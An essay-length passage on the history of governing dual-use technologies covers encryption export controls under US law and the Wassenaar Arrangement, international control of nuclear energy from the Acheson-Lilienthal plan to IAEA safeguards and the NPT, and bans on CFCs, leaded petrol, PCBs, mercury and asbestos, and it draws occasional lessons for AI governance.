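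That September the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened, so the opinion binds no court. In January 2000 the government issued rules that let anyone post free source code online after notifying officials, and it told Bernstein that he could post his. He argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the case went on until 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify restricting it.

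### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

American controls were unlikely to work if other countries sold the same products. The main forum for preventing this was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996. It began with 33 members and now has 42, including the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, members agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods in nine categories. As under CoCom, each member applies the lists through its own laws, but it now decides alone whether to approve a sale, which diplomats call national discretion. Members also report some of their sales and refusals to one another. The arrangement is a loose form of supply denial, because a member can approve every application without breaking a rule.

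The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list places encryption under "information security", the second part of its telecommunications category. Until 1998, a general exemption for mass-market software covered encryption programs too. In December of that year the United States persuaded the other members to limit the exemption to keys of 64 bits or fewer. The change freed weaker products from control, but governments that had never restricted mass-market encryption software were now supposed to review the stronger kind.

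This success did not last. A 1999 report to the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, a network through which the United States, Britain and their English-speaking allies intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies, and European governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted more of it. In December 2000 Wassenaar's members removed the 64-bit limit from the exemption.

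### Why the controls gave way

Competition from foreign suppliers is one explanation for the relaxation. The best evidence for it is that in June 2000 the European Union announced it would end encryption controls among its members and close trading partners, and in July the United States adopted similar terms for the same countries. But American officials had kept their controls for years even though foreign products were available. When the engineer Philip Karn told a court that the algorithms he wanted to export were already available abroad, the judge called this a foreign-policy dispute and declined to consider it.

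Industry pressure fits the timing better. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. Two of the five committees that handled the bill rewrote it to allow strict controls. Gore announced the change before the full House could vote. He was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. By changing the regulations itself, the administration also avoided a law that would have limited its power to tighten them again. The armed forces also had reason to favour relaxation, because they wanted to buy commercial software with good security, and companies were unlikely to build it if they could not export it.

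The courts probably added to the pressure. Four months before Gore's announcement, the Ninth Circuit had recognized a right to publish source code, and the government had reason to fear a defeat in the Supreme Court. But the January 2000 rules also freed finished commercial products for export, which the ruling did not require.

Free software also weakened the controls. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit. It soon spread abroad. A grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. However, the controls lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared, so free code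 alone cannot explain their end.

Finally, the government may have found other ways to intercept communications. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, and the administration proposed an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption. Diffie and Landau add that intelligence agencies lost interest in the administration's later proposals, which suited police with court orders better than agencies that wanted to intercept traffic in bulk. The January 2000 rules also kept controls on equipment for national networks, the NSA's main target. But the agencies' reasoning was secret. Documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption products. This shows that the NSA looked for alternatives, but not that it was counting on them in 1999.

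Diffie and Landau had a stake in the policy, since Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted to export. But the Congressional Research Service's chronology supports their main dates, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had reached a similar view of the policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its panel of 16 experts, most of whom had security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. On this evidence, commercial demand and its supporters in Congress best explain why the controls ended when they did. Foreign and free software made the controls harder to defend, because the people the government most wanted to keep from using strong encryption could already get it.

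### What is still controlled in 2026

Encryption never left the Wassenaar list. The current text, which the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”* reproduces although Hong Kong is not a member, still covers products that keep data secret with ordinary shared keys longer than 56 bits. It also names newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Nearly all modern encryption exceeds the 56-bit threshold, so the exemptions do most of the work. A mass-market product is exempt if

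- shops or websites sell it to anyone from stock;
- customers can install it without much help from the supplier;
- customers cannot easily change its encryption.

Other exemptions cover bank payments, digital signatures and many smart cards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the United States also leaves publicly available encryption outside its export rules. A company can therefore offer a messaging app with 256-bit keys to the public in most countries, but may need a licence to build a secure network for a foreign ministry. The list also includes tools designed to break encryption.

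Wassenaar members can still agree on routine changes. In December 2025 they revised entries on lasers and cameras and removed some underwater lighting that no longer had military value, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) reports that South Korea added about 80 updates from Wassenaar and three similar groups to its own rules in September 2026.

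New technologies are harder to add to the control list because any member can block an addition. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions, and that a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement. The EU began adding its own entries in 2025 and extended them in November 2026, mainly for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials have also discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it. Russia remained a member at the end of 2025.

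### Controlling products and controlling copies

Diffie and Landau judge that American export controls held back the widespread use of encryption for forty years, until the 1990s. The controls could do this because most people use whatever security comes with their computer, and a few large, identifiable companies decided what security to include. The NSA benefited as long as most messages stayed readable, even if some foreigners had strong encryption.

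The controls were much worse at stopping a particular person from getting a particular program. In Karn's case, the State Department let him export a book of source code but not a disk with the same code, although anyone abroad could have typed in the code from the book. Once PGP was on foreign computers, officials could not recall it. Restricting copyable software is therefore more useful when the harm comes from everyone using it by default than when one determined user could cause the harm.

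Encryption programs were also unusually easy to make. A student or lone programmer could write a strong one on an ordinary computer from published mathematics. The most capable AI models take scarce equipment or secret data to create, so a government would have fewer makers to watch and a better chance of controlling the first copy, at least until the maker published it.

Weak encryption also remained in software long after the United States lifted the export rules behind it in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using 512-bit public keys, which are short enough to break. Software makers had included support for these keys to comply with the export rules of the 1990s.

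## Nuclear energy: control of a technology expected to become general

Many of the officials and scientists who first negotiated over nuclear technology expected it to spread through the whole economy. States have restricted it more thoroughly than any other technology, and today it has few uses outside electricity, medicine and weapons. Sceptics therefore say that it is no precedent for controlling a general-purpose technology, despite those early expectations.

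### What people expected between 1945 and 1960

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) quotes a 1945 assessment of the peaceful uses of atomic energy by four leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, for the US War Department. The physicists thought they could foresee the future of atomic energy no better than Michael Faraday's contemporaries could foresee the results of electromagnetic induction, which made electric power possible. They saw no significant obstacle to using atomic energy to supply heat and power on the scale of world consumption at the time, and said its greatest benefit might be in treating cancer. But they expected reactors to supplement coal and oil, and saw no scientific basis for a reactor light enough to drive a car or an aircraft.

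Politicians and companies were less cautious. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the United Nations, said in June 1946 that the world was about to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Three years later another Soviet delegate falsely claimed that his country was already using it to level mountains and irrigate deserts. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower spoke of applying atomic energy to farming and medicine and of bringing electricity to "power-starved areas of the world". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians dispute whether he meant existing reactors or nuclear fusion.

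Governments also spent money on these hopes. The United States put about $1 billion into a nuclear-powered bomber between 1946 and 1961. In 1957 it started Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions, and one early plan was to blast out a harbour in Alaska with hydrogen bombs. Ford exhibited a model of a car with a small reactor in the back.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

Barnard and Oppenheimer were two of the five consultants the State Department asked in January 1946 to study international control. The consultants wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw it.

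The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection alone could not work. Making fuel for power and making material for bombs take mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium separation plant. Inspectors would also have to track scientists, and they could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about. The consultants doubted that able people would want the job.

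They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run everything dangerous and license the rest.

| For the Authority alone | Open to nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel |
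| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

If the Authority owned all uranium mines, cheating would be easier to recognise, because any mine a government opened itself would be illegal, whatever the ore was for. This approach depended on uranium being indispensable to atomic energy. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

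The plan would have restricted civilian power as well as weapons. The "safe" reactors needed fuel from dangerous ones, which would also generate electricity. The consultants expected the two kinds to produce about equal amounts of power, so the Authority would have owned about half of the industry.

Denatured fuel was supposed to contain additives that made it useless for bombs until someone removed them. The consultants thought that a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Experts at the time believed denaturing would work, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that it is not technically possible. Correcting the mistake would have meant putting even more of the power industry under the Authority or accepting a larger risk.

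The consultants thought that the prospect of many peaceful uses would make control easier, whereas sceptics usually assume that generality makes it harder. They reasoned that an agency that built reactors and led research could attract better staff than one that only searched for violations, and would learn of new methods before a violator could use them.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

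According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal because he trusted him to defend American interests. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under his plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he shifted mining and refining towards private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

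The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned about Soviet uranium and then abandoned the plan without giving up much.

Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would remain. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. By November the Soviet position had changed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection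 bodies within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted, according to OSTI's *International control*, part of a US Energy Department history.

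Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. According to OSTI, the United States was bringing its soldiers home and saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat, so it would not give up the bomb without adequate international controls. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough, and they think both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda.

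The expected civilian value of atomic energy was one of these causes, but probably a minor one. In March 1947 Gromyko objected that the Authority could interfere in other countries' economies. Such interference would have mattered more if atomic power became a major industry. The United States had refused international control of civil aviation in 1933 partly because it expected to gain a lot from airlines. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology itself, even though its lead there was much larger, but on terms that protected that lead.

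### Atoms for Peace and how safeguards work

By the time Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the Soviet Union had the bomb and American secrecy had lost much of its purpose. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became an important supplier. Most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States, the Soviet Union or a few others.

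Suppliers could make inspection a condition of sale, and the IAEA checked the plants and materials that each deal covered. International ownership had disappeared from the scheme but the idea of early warning had survived, according to a 2019 book chapter by Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The agency also had to promote nuclear energy, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers this combination of inspection and promotion as a possible model. Promotion carried the risk that civilian help would lead to weapons programmes, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving such help were more likely to start them.

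Today most countries without nuclear weapons accept "comprehensive" safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material:

1. The government declares the material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of everything that enters, leaves or stays.
3. Inspectors count and measure the material and compare it with the accounts. They leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
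4. If they cannot resolve a serious discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report the country to the Security Council.

The inspectors aim to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. They aim to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the plutonium has been separated, and within three months if it is still in used fuel. A large power reactor discharges some 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, but in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

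Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract the plutonium, are much harder to check. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras and constant monitoring. The consultants therefore had more reason to worry about inspection at some plants than at others.

They were also right about secret sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared enrichment programme while the IAEA inspected its declared material. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary.

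### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of the world accepted comprehensive safeguards through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Its parties recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The others promised not to acquire nuclear explosives and to accept inspection. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised to help them develop it, and all parties agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. As Rosenthal and Stern explain, parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards.

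The negotiators also had to deal with nuclear explosives meant for excavation. A nuclear device for digging a canal is physically a bomb, so the treaty banned non-nuclear states from owning either. Article V promised these states the benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination, at a charge for the devices that would be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research. Brazil and India refused to join because they wanted to keep the option of making their own devices, though Brazil joined thirty years later.

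Article V is important evidence because it concerns a capability that some governments thought would be economically valuable. Most non-nuclear states gave up the right to own it in exchange for a promise of access. But few of them could have developed it soon, so for many the sacrifice was small.

President John F. Kennedy feared that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. AI Safety Fundamentals counts nine in 2023, only three of which acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty was not the only reason the number stayed low, since American allies such as Japan and West Germany also relied on American protection.

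### What became of the expectations

Nuclear power did become a major source of electricity, but its share peaked in the 1990s. The figures below are approximate.

| Year | Nuclear share of world electricity |
|---|---|
| 1960 | under 1% |
| 1973 | 3% |
| 1985 | 15% |
| 1996 | 17–18% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2023 | 9% |

Reactors worldwide produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006, while total generation grew by more than half. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but there were 104 that year.

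The physicists of 1945 were right about medicine, where doctors use radioactive materials in tens of millions of scans and treatments a year. In farming, plant breeders have used radiation to create more than 3,000 crop varieties, and governments have eradicated some insect pests by releasing sterilised males. Navies run submarines on reactors and Russia has nuclear icebreakers, but only a handful of nuclear merchant ships have sailed, and no car or aircraft has run on a reactor.

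The United States carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1973. The Soviet Union used more than a hundred, mostly for geological surveys and oil and gas projects, before stopping in 1988. No non-nuclear state ever received one under Article V. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, which strengthened the case that nobody could tell peaceful explosions from weapons tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit both, but it has not come into force.

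In 1963 Lilienthal conceded that atomic energy had not become what he and other experts had expected, as *Technological Internationalism and World Order* recounts. Even abundant nuclear electricity might not have made reactors a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense. A factory motor runs the same on electricity from a reactor or a coal plant, so switching to nuclear power gives the factory's owner no reason to invent anything new. Nuclear power would have had to be far cheaper than its substitutes, or usable where they were not, to change what other industries could do.

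### Whether control kept it narrow

The growth of nuclear power did not slow after the NPT came into force, which suggests that international control did not hold it back. Nuclear power's share of electricity rose more than fivefold between 1973 and 1996, and countries started building more reactors in the mid-1970s than at any time since. Inspections don't seem to deter countries from using it either. Slovakia gets more than half its electricity from reactors and Hungary nearly half, both under comprehensive safeguards. The United States and Russia, which have no duty to accept inspections, each get less than a fifth. France is the exception among the nuclear-weapon states, at about two-thirds.

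Cost explains more of nuclear energy's limited spread than international control does. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose. Orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That accident and the worse ones at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 led to stricter rules, and Italy and Germany eventually closed all their reactors. Two American reactors that opened in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Some of this cost comes from safety regulation, so national governments did restrict the industry, but each chose its own rules without an international agreement.

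Nuclear-powered cars and aircraft were impractical because a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the people near it. No treaty barred the United States from building a nuclear-powered bomber, but its programme failed to produce a practical aircraft.

International control probably mattered most for excavation. The 1963 test ban prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which would have made it hard to blast a canal across Central America. But the United States had already shelved the Alaskan harbour in 1962, after local people and scientists objected and no commercial customer appeared. The test ban did allow fully contained underground explosions, and American companies joined the government in using three to release natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody marketed it.

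India is the strongest evidence that controls held back nuclear power. Suppliers cut off most nuclear trade with it after its 1974 nuclear test, and its reactors remained small and few. But nuclear power still provides only about 3 per cent of India's electricity, even though the suppliers lifted their restrictions in 2008.

The effect of the early restrictions is harder to assess. Under a 1946 law, the US government owned all fissile material and kept reactor technology secret, and it did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. Students have never been able to experiment with plutonium at home as they can with computers. Wider access might have produced uses that nobody has thought of. It would also have produced more accidents and perhaps more bombs, and the obstacles of cost and shielding would have remained. Those obstacles seem to be the main reasons nuclear technology stayed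 narrow.

### The selection effect

Economists call a technology general-purpose after it has spread. If early government restrictions keep a promising technology in narrow use, it never joins the list of general-purpose technologies, so anyone who searches that list for controlled technologies will miss it. This is a selection effect, an error that arises when how cases are chosen is linked to the outcome being studied.

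Suppose twenty inventions could become general-purpose. Governments control five of them early, and those five stay narrow. Of the other fifteen, ten spread through the economy and five fail for commercial reasons. A historian studying the ten that spread will correctly report that governments controlled none of them, even though governments controlled a quarter of the original twenty. The claim that no general-purpose technology has ever been controlled may therefore be true partly because early control can keep a technology from becoming general-purpose.

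Modern comparisons can make the same error. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) lists being general-purpose as a feature that AI has and nuclear weapons lack. This has always been true of the weapons, but an official in 1946 could not have been so sure that atomic energy as a whole would not become general-purpose.

A sceptic's best reply is that the selection-effect argument needs real examples of technologies that would have spread without control. Nuclear energy is the most obvious candidate, but it seems to have stayed narrow mainly for other reasons. Early restrictions also don't always prevent a technology from becoming general-purpose. States banned biological weapons in 1972, a year before scientists first used genetic engineering to make a modified organism, and biotechnology became general-purpose anyway. The selection effect therefore requires states to restrict the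 capability itself, which sceptics say they hardly ever agree to do.

The sceptic can also cite Zaidi and Dafoe's observation that nuclear technology's economic value was still unclear between 1943 and 1951, whereas AI is already a major economic technology. States can bargain more easily over industries that may exist one day than over those that already employ voters and pay taxes. This is a strong reply, but it narrows the claim to say that states have not limited a technology once their economies depended on it. The historical record is much weaker evidence about whether they can limit a technology earlier, or limit a future and more dangerous form of it.

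The nuclear case shows that states will negotiate over a technology they expect to become general, and that most will accept inspection and give up one capability, nuclear weapons. But the regime they accepted did not limit the size of each country's nuclear power industry, and it has only had to cover a technology with few uses. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 sites. If cars and aircraft had run on reactors, inspectors would have had to track fuel in millions of vehicles.

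## Ozone-depleting chemicals, lead and mercury: banning a product inside a pervasive industry

Governments restricted nuclear technology before anyone knew how widely it would spread, but they have also banned several industrial chemicals that companies were already using throughout the economy. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. No single chemical is a general-purpose technology, but refrigeration, motor vehicles and electricity supply all relied on substances that are now banned.

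### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers first sold CFCs in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, replacing ones that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were also cheap, so companies later used them in air conditioners, foams, spray cans and solvents for cleaning microchips. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* puts the American industries under threat from a ban at more than $350 billion in current dollars. But only around twenty companies made nearly all the CFCs sold outside the communist countries. The largest, DuPont, made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's supply, according to *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986).

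Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required richer countries only to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. The parties agreed on a complete ban in 1990, brought the date forward in 1992 and added more chemicals. The treaty has a separate article for each group of chemicals (NUS Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 2019, contents), so the parties could tighten one limit without reopening the others.

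The ban exempts uses "agreed by the Parties to be essential", according to the treaty text reproduced by the University of Oregon. A use qualifies only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no acceptable alternative exists. Governments apply for a quantity, technical experts review the request and the parties decide. The main example was asthma inhalers, which companies kept filling with CFCs for years after the general ban, until they had inhalers that worked with other gases. The last of these exemptions ended in the mid-2010s.

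The protocol also limits trade with countries that stay outside it. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties starting in January 1990 and exports to them starting in January 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. A non-party could avoid the trade bans by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits. A party that refused to accept a later amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment covered.

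Poorer countries had ten more years to meet the first targets, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their costs of switching away from the chemicals. Richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. Richer countries had phased them out by the end of 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists detected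 the violation from air samples, without inspecting a factory.

### Barrett's argument about trade limits

A country that keeps using CFCs while others stop gets most of the benefit of a healthier ozone layer at none of the cost, so it is tempted to cheat, as in any collaboration problem. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (1999) argues that the trade limits made joining more like a coordination problem, because each country that joined made staying out more costly.

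Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out of the treaty but loses 0.5 in trade for every member that refuses to deal with it. It would stay out if there were 12 members, because it would lose only 6, but it would do better to join if there were 30, because it would lose 15. The tipping point is 20 members, and a treaty with fewer might never grow. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by coming into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Ulrich Wagner which found that, because of the trade limits, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

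Threats of trade sanctions are often not credible, because the countries imposing them would lose trade too. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because members feared that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. Blocking imports from those countries would protect the members' own cuts. He writes that the parties never had to carry out the threat, and that a similar, mostly implicit threat worked when Russia was about to miss its targets in the 1990s.

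Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, disputes this starting point, arguing that cutting CFCs would have been worth the cost to the United States even if no other country had done so. If he is right, the United States, the largest producer, had no incentive to free-ride. That does not explain why other countries followed, and the trade limits may still have influenced them. The effect of those limits is hard to separate from that of the fund, because China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to pay poorer countries' costs.

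Barrett doubts that the method would work for most environmental problems. Customs officers can identify a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which experts judged unworkable. A climate treaty would need that kind of rule, since making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Linking trade to another goal can also fail because countries don't coordinate. In laboratory games, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players tried linkage more often when any one of them could impose it, but succeeded more often when it required a majority vote.

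### Whether substitutes came before the treaty

Sunstein and others say that American companies had already begun moving to safer chemicals by the time of the negotiations, so the treaty required little of them. DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international rules offered DuPont and a few others a more profitable market in replacements. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, claimed instead that the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier.

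*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested these accounts. Manufacturers had looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, when they expected replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. Dugoua counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared the counts with those for other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

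Dugoua found that patents climbed gradually after the treaty, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until there was a market for them, since patents would then have jumped at once. Chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, but nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic or how to adapt existing equipment to them. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight CFC producers had agreed to share toxicity tests on one candidate and hoped for results in five years. However, C2ES (2015) notes that companies developed some processes for making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one family of substitutes, in response to the 1974 warning.

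Dugoua provides good evidence that most of the development work came after 1987, but less conclusive evidence about how much of it the treaty caused. In March 1988 scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone loss to CFCs, and the parties adopted the full ban during the years she studied. She found a similar rise in patents for chemicals that consumers never saw, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. Companies may still have expected the US government to act on its own.

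Dugoua concludes that the modest cuts of 1987 made stricter ones cheaper, because they gave companies a reason to do the research. According to Falkner (2005), the chemical companies first opposed a binding treaty, later supported it and then competed to sell the replacements. These included HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFC use by 80 per cent or more over several decades.

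### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and leaded petrol became standard nearly everywhere. Refiners could also prevent knocking by processing the fuel differently or adding other ingredients, at slightly greater cost. Unleaded petrol spread in the United States from 1975, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which strengthened the case for removing the remaining lead from petrol.

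No worldwide treaty banned leaded petrol. A 1998 agreement required its mostly European parties to give it up, but most other countries acted under their own laws. In 2002, when more than a hundred countries still sold it, the UN Environment Programme began a campaign with oil companies and governments to end its use in cars. Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive, resisted, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

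Lead from exhausts mostly poisons people near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do. Every country shares the benefit of a ban on CFCs. The end of leaded petrol is therefore good evidence that an ingredient can disappear from a worldwide industry, but not that rival countries will accept binding mutual limits.

### PCBs and mercury

Electrical companies used polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) as insulating fluids in transformers and capacitors because they hardly burn. PCBs also persist for decades and accumulate in animals and people. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers such long-lasting pollutants, banned new production and set deadlines for parties to take PCBs out of use in equipment by 2025 and deal with the waste by 2028. The hardest decisions came before the treaty, as the only American manufacturer stopped making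 PCBs in 1977 and nearly all others had stopped by the mid-1990s. The remaining clean-up was expensive, and a UN assessment in 2016 estimated that more than four-fifths of the contaminated oil and equipment still awaited disposal.

The Minamata Convention of 2013 is named after a Japanese city where a chemical factory's mercury waste poisoned thousands of people. It sets different end dates for different products. Parties had to stop making and trading most mercury thermometers, batteries and switches by 2020. In 2023 they agreed to do the same for the remaining general-purpose fluorescent lamps by 2027. In November 2025 they agreed to phase out dental amalgam, the mercury alloy in silver-coloured fillings, by 2034.

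The product bans do not apply to items essential for military use or civil protection. They also do little about small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury emissions. Miners use mercury to separate gold from crushed ore. Parties with a lot of such mining must write a national plan and reduce mercury use, but must eliminate it only "where feasible". Other methods exist, but more than ten million people do this work, often illegally and in remote places, and a government cannot deal with them as it would with twenty chemical companies.

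### The blocked listing of chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement roofing and pipes. Breathing in the fibres can cause cancer decades later, and about 70 countries have banned asbestos. Listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 would require exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but would not require the remaining countries to ban it. The treaty's parties have already listed the other main types of asbestos and the lead additives in petrol.

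The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile, but the parties have failed to agree at every conference that has considered it since 2006, most recently in 2025. Listing a chemical requires consensus, so a single government can block it. Russia and Kazakhstan, two of the largest producers, have been among the most persistent objectors, and Canada objected while it still had asbestos mines. In 2023 several governments proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical when consensus failed, but the parties did not adopt the change.

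### The plastics talks

Negotiators from more than 180 countries have been working on a plastics treaty since 2022 and were supposed to finish in two years. They failed to agree in Busan in 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. Most governments want binding limits on production, which forecasters expect to triple by 2060. According to Blick's *Le futur traité sur le plastique indigne les scientifiques*, a smaller group of mainly oil producers, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, wants the treaty to deal with waste instead. The United States also opposed the Geneva draft.

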